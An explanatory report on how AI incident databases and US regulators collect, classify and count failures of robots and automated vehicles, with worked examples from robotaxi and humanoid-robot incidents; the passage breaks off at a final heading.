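# Incident databases for robots and automated vehicles: how failures are collected, classified and linked to attacks

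## What is an AI incident, and who records them?

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system harmed someone or something, or nearly did. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, lists the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner as incident 3, one of its earliest entries. When *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database, incident 3 had 18 reports, and people disagreed about how much technology and human factors had each contributed to the crashes.

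An incident database keeps records of failures easy to find after the news coverage has ended. It gives each event a permanent number, groups later reports under it, and lets people search by type of machine, company or harm, even if they never knew the event happened. McGregor gives the example of an engineer who is building a self-driving car with image recognition. Searching the AIID, the engineer finds incident 36, in which a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. The engineer then knows to include pictures of people on passing vehicles in the car's safety tests. Someone who followed only self-driving car news would have had no reason to remember this incident, because it didn't involve a self-driving car.

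What a count of incidents in a database means depends on which events its editors include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that the field had not agreed on which events to include as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both harm and near misses.

### Three definitions and one red light

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because the AIID's editors record what public documents claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true.

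The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). These are injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to these harms but has not.

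The European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts and shows that the Act sets a higher bar. A serious incident must involve a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act needs a narrow term because serious incidents trigger legal duties. Under Article 73, a provider must notify the authorities within 2 days of a serious infrastructure disruption, within 10 days of a death and within 15 days in other cases.

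Suppose that a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel runs a red light and hits no one.

| Definition | What must have happened | Does the red light count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm | Ordinarily yes |
| OECD, "incident" | Actual harm of one of four kinds | No; it is a hazard |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm, or another of the listed outcomes | No |

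For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm when the system helped to set up a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. A robotaxi running a red light fits that description if a driver on the cross street brakes in time. It usually does not fit if the robotaxi notices its own mistake and stops short, because a built-in safeguard has worked. If the robotaxi runs the light at a deserted junction, nothing has to intervene, so the near-harm test seems to exclude the event. But the guide has a separate convention for driving, under which an unsafe manoeuvre is "ordinarily incident-level", so an editor would probably still admit it.

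The example would not have to be reported in the EU, because nobody was hurt and the reporting duty largely excludes vehicles. Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is not one of those provisions. Even a fatal robotaxi crash would therefore seem to fall first under vehicle law. The reporting duty's start date has also become more complicated. The European Commission had planned for the rules to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment has since moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

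### Near misses, hazards, vulnerabilities and attacks

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker nearby cuts the power. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as a robot whose software is known to lose track of people who crouch. The AIID files hazards separately, as "issues". Perset and Aranda use "hazard" for both near misses and these conditions, so a search for hazards in OECD data returns both.

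The difference matters in practice because investigators can learn from a near miss, before anyone is hurt, that a dangerous sequence can occur in real use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

"Vulnerability" and "attack" come from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit one. For example, if a delivery robot's camera system misreads an altered road sign, that weakness is a vulnerability, and a laboratory paper demonstrating it would enter the AIID as an issue. Altering a sign on a public street to mislead the robot is an attack. The result is an incident if the robot then drives into a cyclist, and a near miss if the cyclist swerves clear. Atherton and McGregor would count the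 swerve as near harm because a real target was in danger and an outside event prevented the collision, but they tell editors not to treat every blocked attempt that way.

The collision with the cyclist is also an AI security incident. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) defines that term by adding one condition to the OECD's definition. The confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system must have been compromised, and one of the OECD's four harms must have followed. The swerve therefore does not qualify. One vulnerability can contribute to several incidents, and one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities.

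Bieringer and colleagues distinguish security incidents from other harm by the presence of an attacker, but this definition does not mention one. They take "integrity" to mean accuracy and completeness. Read literally, the definition would therefore cover a robot whose camera becomes inaccurate because of dirt and which then hits someone, even with no attacker involved. For robots and vehicles, it seems safer to read the definition as requiring an attacker, because a worn sensor and a spoofed one can produce the same crash.

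### Robots, automated driving and driver assistance

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, a drone or an automated vehicle. Harm from such a machine tends to have several causes, and the software may be only one of them. To account for this, Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly, so that it can include sensors, mechanical components, human operators and working routines. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action or omission, so the AI need not be the sole cause or even the main one. A factory arm that repeats a fixed programme and crushes a hand probably wouldn't count as an AI incident, because nothing in the arm perceives or predicts anything. If the same arm had a camera and a learned model that failed to detect the hand, the injury would be an AI incident.

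For road vehicles, the main question is who is driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task under set conditions. This corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise at all times. A driverless robotaxi runs on an ADS. A private car that keeps its lane and distance on the motorway while its owner watches the road has Level 2 assistance, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat marketing labels as technical conclusions.

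If a Level 2 car had run the red light, the record would have to cover two failures, the system's and the driver's, because the driver should have braked. The robotaxi has no driver in the car. US regulators collect crash reports on both kinds of system, and a total that combines them is a poor measure of either.

### The two models: aviation files and the CVE list

The people who set up the AIID copied two older kinds of record, one of which was the aviation accident file. McGregor describes the US National Transportation Safety Board's database, where users can filter cases by place, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, then read a full narrative. Before a case is finished, experts work through flight logs and examine both the technology and what people did. McGregor partly credits this practice for the 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970.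 It is hard to tell how much it contributed, because safety equipment and pilot training also improved over those decades.

Aviation defines "incident" differently, which can confuse people who move between the fields. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them. By that usage, the robotaxi's red light would be an incident because nobody was hurt, which is why the OECD does not call it one.

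The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999 and gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability one identifier. In 2020 it held 141,076 entries. The list is useful mainly because other people build on it. Some attach severity scores to the identifiers, others write research about them, and companies can check whether a warning concerns a weakness they have already repaired. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still acknowledges the CVE programme as an inspiration for the AIID.

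In effect the AIID puts CVE-style numbers on aviation-style events. McGregor's design also followed CVE in leaving classification to outsiders, who could lay their own sets of categories over the numbered incidents. At first the incidents did not even have titles, because the companies and civil-society groups behind the project would have struggled to agree on them. (Titles came later, and the current guide has rules for writing them.)

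The AIID could not copy aviation's investigations. It relies on public documents, mostly news, and its editors cannot demand a robotaxi's driving logs. An aviation file can often explain why an aircraft crashed, but an AIID entry can be no better than its sources, and for a new incident the source may be a single article from the day after. AI systems also operate in more varied settings than airliners, so the editors have to accommodate machines and failures that nobody foresaw when the database began.

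### The main databases

Public incident databases draw mostly on news reports, research papers and submissions, while official ones depend on reports that companies, employers or hospitals must make by law. Bieringer and colleagues expect first-party reports to become more common for AI generally once laws such as the EU AI Act require them.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists weaknesses in AI models and software. The June 2026 figures come from a snapshot in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

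| Database | Operator | Source of reports | What an entry describes | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | News, public documents, submissions | An event of alleged harm or near harm | 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026, per Wang and colleagues |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | News articles | An incident or a hazard | Over 16,600 entries in July 2026, per Bieringer and colleagues |
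| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | News and submissions | An incident or a public controversy | 2,249 records on 17 June 2026, per Wang and colleagues |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE, a US non-profit that works for government | Research papers and news | An attack on an AI system or misuse of one, real or staged by researchers | 31 in July 2026, per Bieringer and colleagues |
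| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | Contributors, research papers, news | A vulnerability, or a report of one | Over 1,500 entries in July 2026, per Bieringer and colleagues |
| US road-crash file | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Compulsory company reports | A crash that involves an ADS or Level 2 assistance | – |
| US workplace-injury file | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Compulsory employer reports | A severe injury at work, with or without a machine | – |
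| US medical-device file | Food and Drug Administration | Compulsory reports from manufacturers and hospitals, and voluntary ones | A death, injury or malfunction linked to a device | – |

The official files have no totals because a single figure for each would be misleading. A total for the crash file would combine ADS crashes with Level 2 crashes, and totals for the other two would mostly count events that involved no AI.

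The remaining figures are not directly comparable. The OECD's total is more than ten times the AIID's, largely because the two are compiled differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that starts from a service processing over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out events that look like incidents or hazards, and both count toward the total. The pipeline collects articles on an event for four days, so later coverage, such as a verdict or an investigator's findings, is likely to enter as a separate event. In the AIID, a person would attach such an article to the existing incident. The OECD does not claim to verify the news stories, and its page gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

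The size of even a single database depends on what is counted. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) cite March 2026 figures of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for the AIID, or about four reports per incident. For AVID, they found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the public website, but Bieringer and colleagues give more than 1,500 entries a few months later. The two teams probably counted different parts of the collection, since growth can hardly explain a gap of that size. The highest incident number on the AIID's front page (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) was 1697 on 21 September 2026, but this is not a count of incidents, because editors retire identifiers when two entries turn out to describe the same event.

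Adding the databases together does not help, because they overlap to an unknown degree. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC and 16 AIID incidents whose titles contained the word "agent" and found that only six of the 30 distinct events appeared in both. The sample is tiny and concerns software agents more than machines, but it suggests that each database lacks many of the other's incidents.

The public totals cover all kinds of AI. None of the five incidents on the AIID's front page that day in September involved a robot or an automated vehicle. Two were about police officers who misused a licence-plate reader system to track women. The other three concerned a medical note-taking tool, sexual deepfakes and a chatbot that a man had reportedly used to plan a knife attack.

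## How does a news report become a database record?

The AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor's workshop slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain why its entries are called "incidents" by ruling out the alternatives. "Accidents" and "failures" would have excluded intentional harm, "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" are not events, and "crashes" was too specific.

Others, including AIAAIC's Pownall, were keeping similar lists at the time. McGregor objected that engineers had to go through these lists link by link and that each reflected one person's view. The AIID opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. It was then a project of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern together with civil-society groups.

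Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. They have expanded their rules as new cases came in. The AI Incident Database calls its criteria "adaptive" because there is no agreed line between an algorithm and an intelligent system to base a fixed rule on.

### A robotaxi and an ambulance

On 1 March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The event is now incident 1543 in the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the entries that editors added from May to July, so it was added at least two months after it happened. The steps below follow the October 2026 edition of the editors' guide, which is newer than the entry but draws heavily on existing practice.

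The submitter first fills in a form with the article's web address, headline, author, publication date and full text. Software can fetch the text, but Atherton and McGregor require a check against the original. Editors may remove advertisements and menus but may not reword the story, because the stored text is the evidence for the entry. The submitter also marks the article as describing an incident or an issue.

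An editor then searches the database for the same event and asks five questions about the story:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The Austin story easily passes the first two because it concerns one street on one day and a car driven by software. The third is less obvious because ordinary cars block ambulances too, but a human driver might well have moved aside. The fourth does not require proof that a patient died, since Atherton and McGregor treat interference with an emergency response as usually enough. A single article can satisfy the fifth if the entry states any doubts clearly.

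An article about a fire chief who worries that robotaxis will block ambulances would fail the first question. Editors would file it as an issue or leave it out.

Next, the editor decides whether the report needs a new incident record. If a regulator later investigates the Austin obstruction, the editor adds its notice to incident 1543 as a further report, and does the same for a lawsuit, recall or apology over that event. If a robotaxi blocks a different ambulance a month later, the editor treats it as a separate incident.

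Editors give each new incident the next number and write a short entry in their own words. They base it on a "baseline" report, which need not be the earliest one. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public document, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing, and then an independent article that is free to read. The entry's date should be the day of the event. If that day is unknown, editors use the date of a lawsuit, of the first public report or, as a last resort, of the baseline article. A chart of incidents by date therefore shows some incidents on the day something was filed or published rather than the day they happened.

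The title of incident 1543 is "Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting". It names the system and the harm, and "reportedly" marks the claim as one that the editors have not verified. A description of about 500 characters follows. Four further fields make the entry searchable, and the guide's rules would fill them roughly like this:

| Field | What it identifies | Likely content for the Austin case |
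|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built or supplied the AI system | Waymo; automated driving system developers |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever operated or used it | Waymo, if the sources show that it ran the car |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Whoever suffered the harm or near harm | Emergency medical services |
| Implicated systems | The technology involved | Waymo Driver; automated driving systems |

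Editors pair a specific name with a general class so that a search for all developers of automated driving systems also finds Waymo. If no source names the developer, editors must not guess it from a product's appearance or a company's market share. Outside groups can then add their own classifications.

The AIID also publishes snapshots, which are downloadable copies of the database as it stood on a given day. The live version changes as editors attach new reports, merge duplicate company names and occasionally withdraw an incident because later reporting has undermined the claim that AI was involved. A company's incident count can therefore change without any new incident, and Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to give the date of the copy they used.

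### Variants

By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports that did not describe incidents, and they expected many more about repeats of the same failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed classifying the backlogged reports as "issues" and the repeated failures as "variants". A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

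One example is facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. If every misidentification became public and needed its own entry, the editors would soon run out of time, and the people who investigate and classify incidents would have more work too. Instead, the first misidentification can get a full entry, and later ones can be listed under it as variants, which takes much less effort.

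McGregor and colleagues also extended the numbering to let people still cite a single event. The full form gives the database, incident and variant, as in AIID:1543.2. Older citations with a single number still work, and the database prefix allows for national databases with their own numbering.

Two similar accidents in Chicago are recorded as separate incidents, 1567 and 1568. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a delivery robot from another company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a bus shelter too. The second crash does not count as a variant of the first because the robots came from different companies and presumably ran different software. If another Serve robot had failed to detect the glass of another shelter, that crash would have been a variant.

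The definition is harder to apply to cars, because news articles rarely explain what went wrong inside the system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* contrasts a car that brakes unexpectedly on a highway with one that misidentifies a stop sign, different failures that reports often lack the technical detail to tell apart. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser "related incident" link. They also let editors give a repeat incident its own number if grouping it with others would hide a distinct place or institution.

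Editors also sometimes put several events under one incident number. Incident 1547 covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, and incident 711 covers a federal investigation of more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes. A count of AIID incidents can therefore be lower than the number of events they cover.

### Can software match reports to incidents?

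Editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could shortlist incidents for them. They removed the issues from the AIID snapshot of 28 October 2024, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained the models on 75% of the data, tuned them on 12.5% and tested them on the remaining 12.5%, or 475 reports.

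The software joins a report's title to its text, cleans the result and turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same for the title and description of every incident. It then ranks the incidents by how similar their embeddings are to the report's.

Incident 2 illustrates why meaning matters here. It concerns a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One report blames "an automated machine" and has 54 in its headline, for the workers who needed treatment. Another blames a robot and has 24 in its headline, for the workers who went to hospital. Software that only looks for shared words has less to work with than a person who can see that both describe the same accident. (The AIID's own description mentions only the 24, so a reader who wants the full toll has to open the reports.)

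The researchers compared four kinds of method:

| Method | How it compares texts | Right incident among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 58.4% |
| BM25 with T5 | Shared words, plus search queries that a language model generates | 70.4% |
| Cross-encoders (two models) | Scores each report and incident as a pair | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Sentence transformers (three models) | Compares embeddings | 97.4% to 98.2% |

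The best model put the right incident in its top three for all but about nine of the 475 test reports. Judging from its other scores, it put the right incident first about 95% of the time. When it was given only titles, the top-three rate fell to 77.2%. Report length made little difference. The top-three rate was 98.9% for reports shorter than the median and 97.3% for longer ones.

Russo and colleagues also fed the model its training reports in date order, 571 at a time, to simulate a growing database. They conclude that performance improves as the data grows. The top-three figures were 92.1%, 94.0%, 88.3%, 95.3% and 95.3%, so performance improved overall, but unevenly. The last figure is also below the main experiment's 98.2%, even though the two training sets were about the same size.

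The larger weakness is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The experiment therefore did not test the editor's first decision, which is whether a report describes a new event. The software would rank old incidents for a new event too, and the top few might look convincing. Cases like the two Chicago bus shelters could lead to a wrong match, because the stories are alike but the incidents are different. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording can hide different causes, and they suggest a trial in the AIID's actual workflow.

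The test was probably also easier than real use. AIID editors write incident descriptions from the reports, so some test reports may have been the sources for the descriptions the software had to find. The results support using the software to suggest possible matches to an editor, but not to decide when to open a new incident.

### One thrashing robot, two OECD entries

The OECD's monitor already automates more than this. It groups the news into events and uses a language model to summarize each one and explain why it is an incident or a hazard. AIAAIC is closer to the AIID because people choose and write its entries, which limits how many it can add.

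The OECD entries *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2 May 2025) and *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (5 May 2025) are a useful test of the machine method. The H1 is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree.

| | 2 May entry | 5 May entry |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Unitree H1 | A "rogue" humanoid, no maker named |
| Setting | Testing in China | A Chinese factory, with the robot attached to a crane |
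| Event | It "attacked" an engineer and knocked over the computer controlling it | It swung its arms violently, tried "to free itself" and damaged property |
| Cause | Badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot | An unspecified malfunction or unintended behaviour |
| Business function | Research and development | Manufacturing |
| Affected | Workers | Workers and business |

The two entries probably describe the same video. Both involve a humanoid robot in China that moved wildly near workers and damaged something, and they appeared three days apart. But the crane appears only in the second entry and Unitree only in the first, so the entries alone are not enough to confirm the match. If they describe one event, the monitor counted it twice and labelled it differently. The duplicate could be due to differences in how the articles described the video, or to timing, since the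 three-day gap is close to the limit of the monitor's four-day window for grouping articles.

The 2 May entry gives the best-supported cause, a fault in the software that keeps the robot balanced. This would make sense for a robot hanging from a crane, because balance software is normally designed for a robot with a floor to push against. Without a floor, the software's corrections could keep failing and growing more violent. But this is only a plausible reading of one machine-written entry, not the finding of an investigation. Neither entry contains evidence that anyone had tampered with the robot.

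"Attacked" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the robot had a target, when it was more likely trying not to fall over. The word also makes malfunctions like this one turn up in searches for deliberate attacks on robots. It appears again in the OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, about an H1 that lunged at a person who had offered a handshake at a festival in Tianjin. The suspected cause was a programming or sensor error. The AIID worded its title for incident 1536 more carefully, saying that a humanoid robot "Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy". This describes the movement and marks both the model and the event as unconfirmed.

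The machine-written explanations also confuse incidents, which the OECD defines as involving actual harm, with hazards. In the Tianjin case nobody reported an injury, but the explanation still treats the event as an incident, partly because "the potential for harm was present". For the 2 May entry, the explanation treats danger to workers as if it were injury. The robot also knocked over a computer, which would have been a better reason if the computer broke, because property damage counts as harm. Three entries are far too few to estimate how often the monitor makes such mistakes, but they are a good reason to read the underlying articles before relying on its labels.

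### What the press leaves out

Software and human editors both depend mostly on news, so a robot's failure usually enters a public database only if a journalist hears about it and thinks it is worth a story.

Deaths, new kinds of failure and dramatic footage all meet that standard. The two H1 events produced three OECD entries, if the first two entries describe the same video, although none describes an injury. A warehouse robot that drops a box every week is unlikely to make the news, even if the same fault could one day injure someone. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to underrepresent harms inside private organisations and overrepresent those that are spectacular or involve prominent companies.

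Companies know about many of the missing failures but have reasons not to report them. McGregor points out that accident records are both safety data and potential evidence in a product-liability case. He thinks security weaknesses are commercially easier to share because companies already work together on them.

Failures also become less newsworthy as they become familiar. The fiftieth robotaxi to block an ambulance may not get the coverage that the first did, so the number of new entries could fall while the number of obstructions rises. The number of reports attached to an incident similarly depends on news interest. McGregor treated it as a measure of public interest when he introduced the database, and noted that heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both.

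English-language stories are also easier for the AIID's editors to find, so Atherton and McGregor tell them to search local outlets and other languages when they can. Where an editor looks strongly affects what gets recorded. While reading about manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton decided to work backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, while only 18 concern robots, vehicles and other AI in the physical world across all countries.

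At least nine of those 18 involve robotaxis, and eight of the nine involve the American companies Waymo or Zoox. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research and should not be read as measures of how often harm occurred. They can't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than those of a company whose failures were reported only in Chinese newspapers or not reported in any newspaper.

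### How large is the AIID?

The table gives counts of incidents and reports, and leaves out identifier numbers.

| Date | Incidents | Reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | – | More than 1,000 | McGregor |
| November 2022 | More than 300 | More than 2,000 | McGregor and colleagues |
| 28 October 2024 | 815 | 3,805, without issues | Russo and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 1,366 | 5,499 | Krawczyk and colleagues |
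| 14 May 2026 | – | 6,173 | McGregor |
| 17 June 2026 | 1,505 | – | Wang and colleagues |

On 21 September, the newest report on the AI Incident Database's front page was number 7977. Like the incident numbers, this is an identifier rather than a count, so the number of reports is probably lower.

The number of reports per incident fell from six or seven in 2022 to about four by March 2026. One likely reason is that editors now add more events that only a few local outlets covered. A newer entry may therefore rest on less evidence than an older one.

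The pace of new entries has increased too. Editors added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 from February to April, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundups* (2026) for those periods. They added 148 from May to July, an increase of more than a third, but part of the increase came from deliberate searches for older cases.

Such searches also change the figures for past years. The batch from May to July includes a February 2025 collision in San Francisco that involved two Waymo robotaxis and injured a cyclist. Adding it raised the 2025 total more than a year after the event. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that its yearly AIID figures may differ from the latest ones for this reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already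 passed the total for 2024, but both numbers could still change. The comparison probably understated 2025 because editors had spent less time finding that year's cases.

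## How are crashes of automated vehicles reported?

News-based databases miss crashes that no journalist covers, but in the United States, companies must report many automated-vehicle crashes to the government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required this since 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and an investigation can lead to a recall.

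In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. CBS News reported in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* that, according to Waymo, the car had detected someone and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo had to report the crash because any crash in which an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian is reportable, however minor the injury.

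### Which crashes must companies report?

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply only to companies that NHTSA has named, including carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as NVIDIA and robotaxi operators. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Private owners and dealers do not have to report.

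A crash is reportable if it happened on a public road in the United States, caused one of the harms on NHTSA's list, and involved a system that was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. "Engaged" includes failed attempts to switch the system on. The 30 seconds matter because control often passes between the system and the driver shortly before a collision. If a driver-assistance system switches off ten seconds before impact and the driver does not react in time, the handover may be part of the cause. A rule that covered only systems still running at impact would miss that crash.

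An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without hitting anything itself. For example, when a robotaxi brakes without reason and the van behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi's company must treat this as a crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed. But there must be an impact. Running a red light without hitting anyone would not by itself require a report, and neither would obstructing an ambulance, as a robotaxi reportedly did in Austin (incident 1543 in the AI Incident Database). NHTSA declined in 2026 to require reports of near misses because this would increase the companies' workload.

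A crash requires a report within five calendar days if someone dies, someone goes to hospital for treatment, an air bag deploys or a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The injured person need not have been in the automated vehicle, and the air bag can be in any vehicle involved. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. Level 2 systems have no monthly report, so their less serious crashes are not included.

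The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which may be long after the crash. Notice can come from any source, including the car's own data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Despite the threat of fines, companies sometimes file incomplete reports. In its first report on a 2023 collision, Cruise, then a robotaxi operator, did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

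The form covers the vehicle's make, model and year, the place, the road, the speed before the crash, what the vehicle hit, the worst injury alleged and whether police investigated. It also has a free-text narrative. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, after removing the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work).

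### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment gave companies more time to report and removed some crashes from the file. In the table, the current rules come from the order itself. The earlier rules come from NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) and, for minor ADS crashes, from a supporting statement by NHTSA (2021).

| Event | Before the amendment | ADS now | Level 2 now |
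|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | As above, if the crash involved one | Within 5 days, if a vehicle struck one | Within 5 days, if a vehicle struck one |
| Air bag deployment, none of the above | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Tow-away, none of the above | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | No report |
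| Any lesser crash | ADS: monthly report if there was injury or property damage. Level 2: no report | Monthly report if the damage passes a test (below) | No report |
| New information | Update for any material change | Update if it affects one of nine fields | Update if it affects one of nine fields |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information | One reports, unless another has different information |

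The amendment also ended the requirement to file a report every month even when there was nothing to report.

A Level 2 crash no longer needs a report if its only listed consequence was a tow. This exempts, for example, a crash in which a car drifts into a barrier with its lane-keeping system on and is towed away, but no air bag deploys and no one goes to hospital.

For an ADS, the damage test excludes a narrower group of crashes. A less serious crash still needs a monthly report if the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The test mainly excludes collisions in which someone else hits the robotaxi and does little damage. These can include a collision that gives a passenger a sore neck, as long as nobody goes to hospital, because injury alone no longer triggers a monthly report.

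NHTSA says it made the change because minor collisions rarely give it anything to act on. AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, objects that a robotaxi struck by another car may have failed to notice the car coming or to get out of its way. A hundred such failures on the same kind of road could reveal a defect, even if one might mean little. The objection is sensible, but AAMVA overstates how much reporting has been lost. It describes the rule as requiring both more than $1,000 of damage and an automated vehicle that was alone or did the striking, whereas under the order either is enough. A robotaxi's collision with a bollard must therefore still be reported even if it does only $200 of damage.

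The $1,000 threshold may also exclude fewer crashes than it seems to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, points out that repairing a modern car after a small bump can easily cost more than that, especially if the car has ADS sensors. Comparisons of crash counts from before and after June 2025 still need to allow for the rule change, because it could lower the counts even if the cars crash just as often.

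### Is the order still in force?

The third amendment to the order, which NHTSA issued on 24 April 2025, requires reporting for three years from that date, until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* instead gave April 2026 as the order's expiry date.

Federal agencies also need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information, and nobody has to respond to a collection without a valid OMB number. OMB last approved the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for three more years. It called this a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection in its public notice, which suggests that the approval had lapsed, but it called the collection "currently approved" in its supporting statement. If there was a gap, a company might use it to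 contest a fine for a missing report from that period. Companies kept filing, though, and the public files now include crashes from September 2026.

A permanent regulation would make the order's expiry date irrelevant. Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose one in November 2025, but in May 2026 NHTSA still described it as planned. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reported that it was still on the government's list of proposed rules in July 2026.

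### Why rows are not crashes

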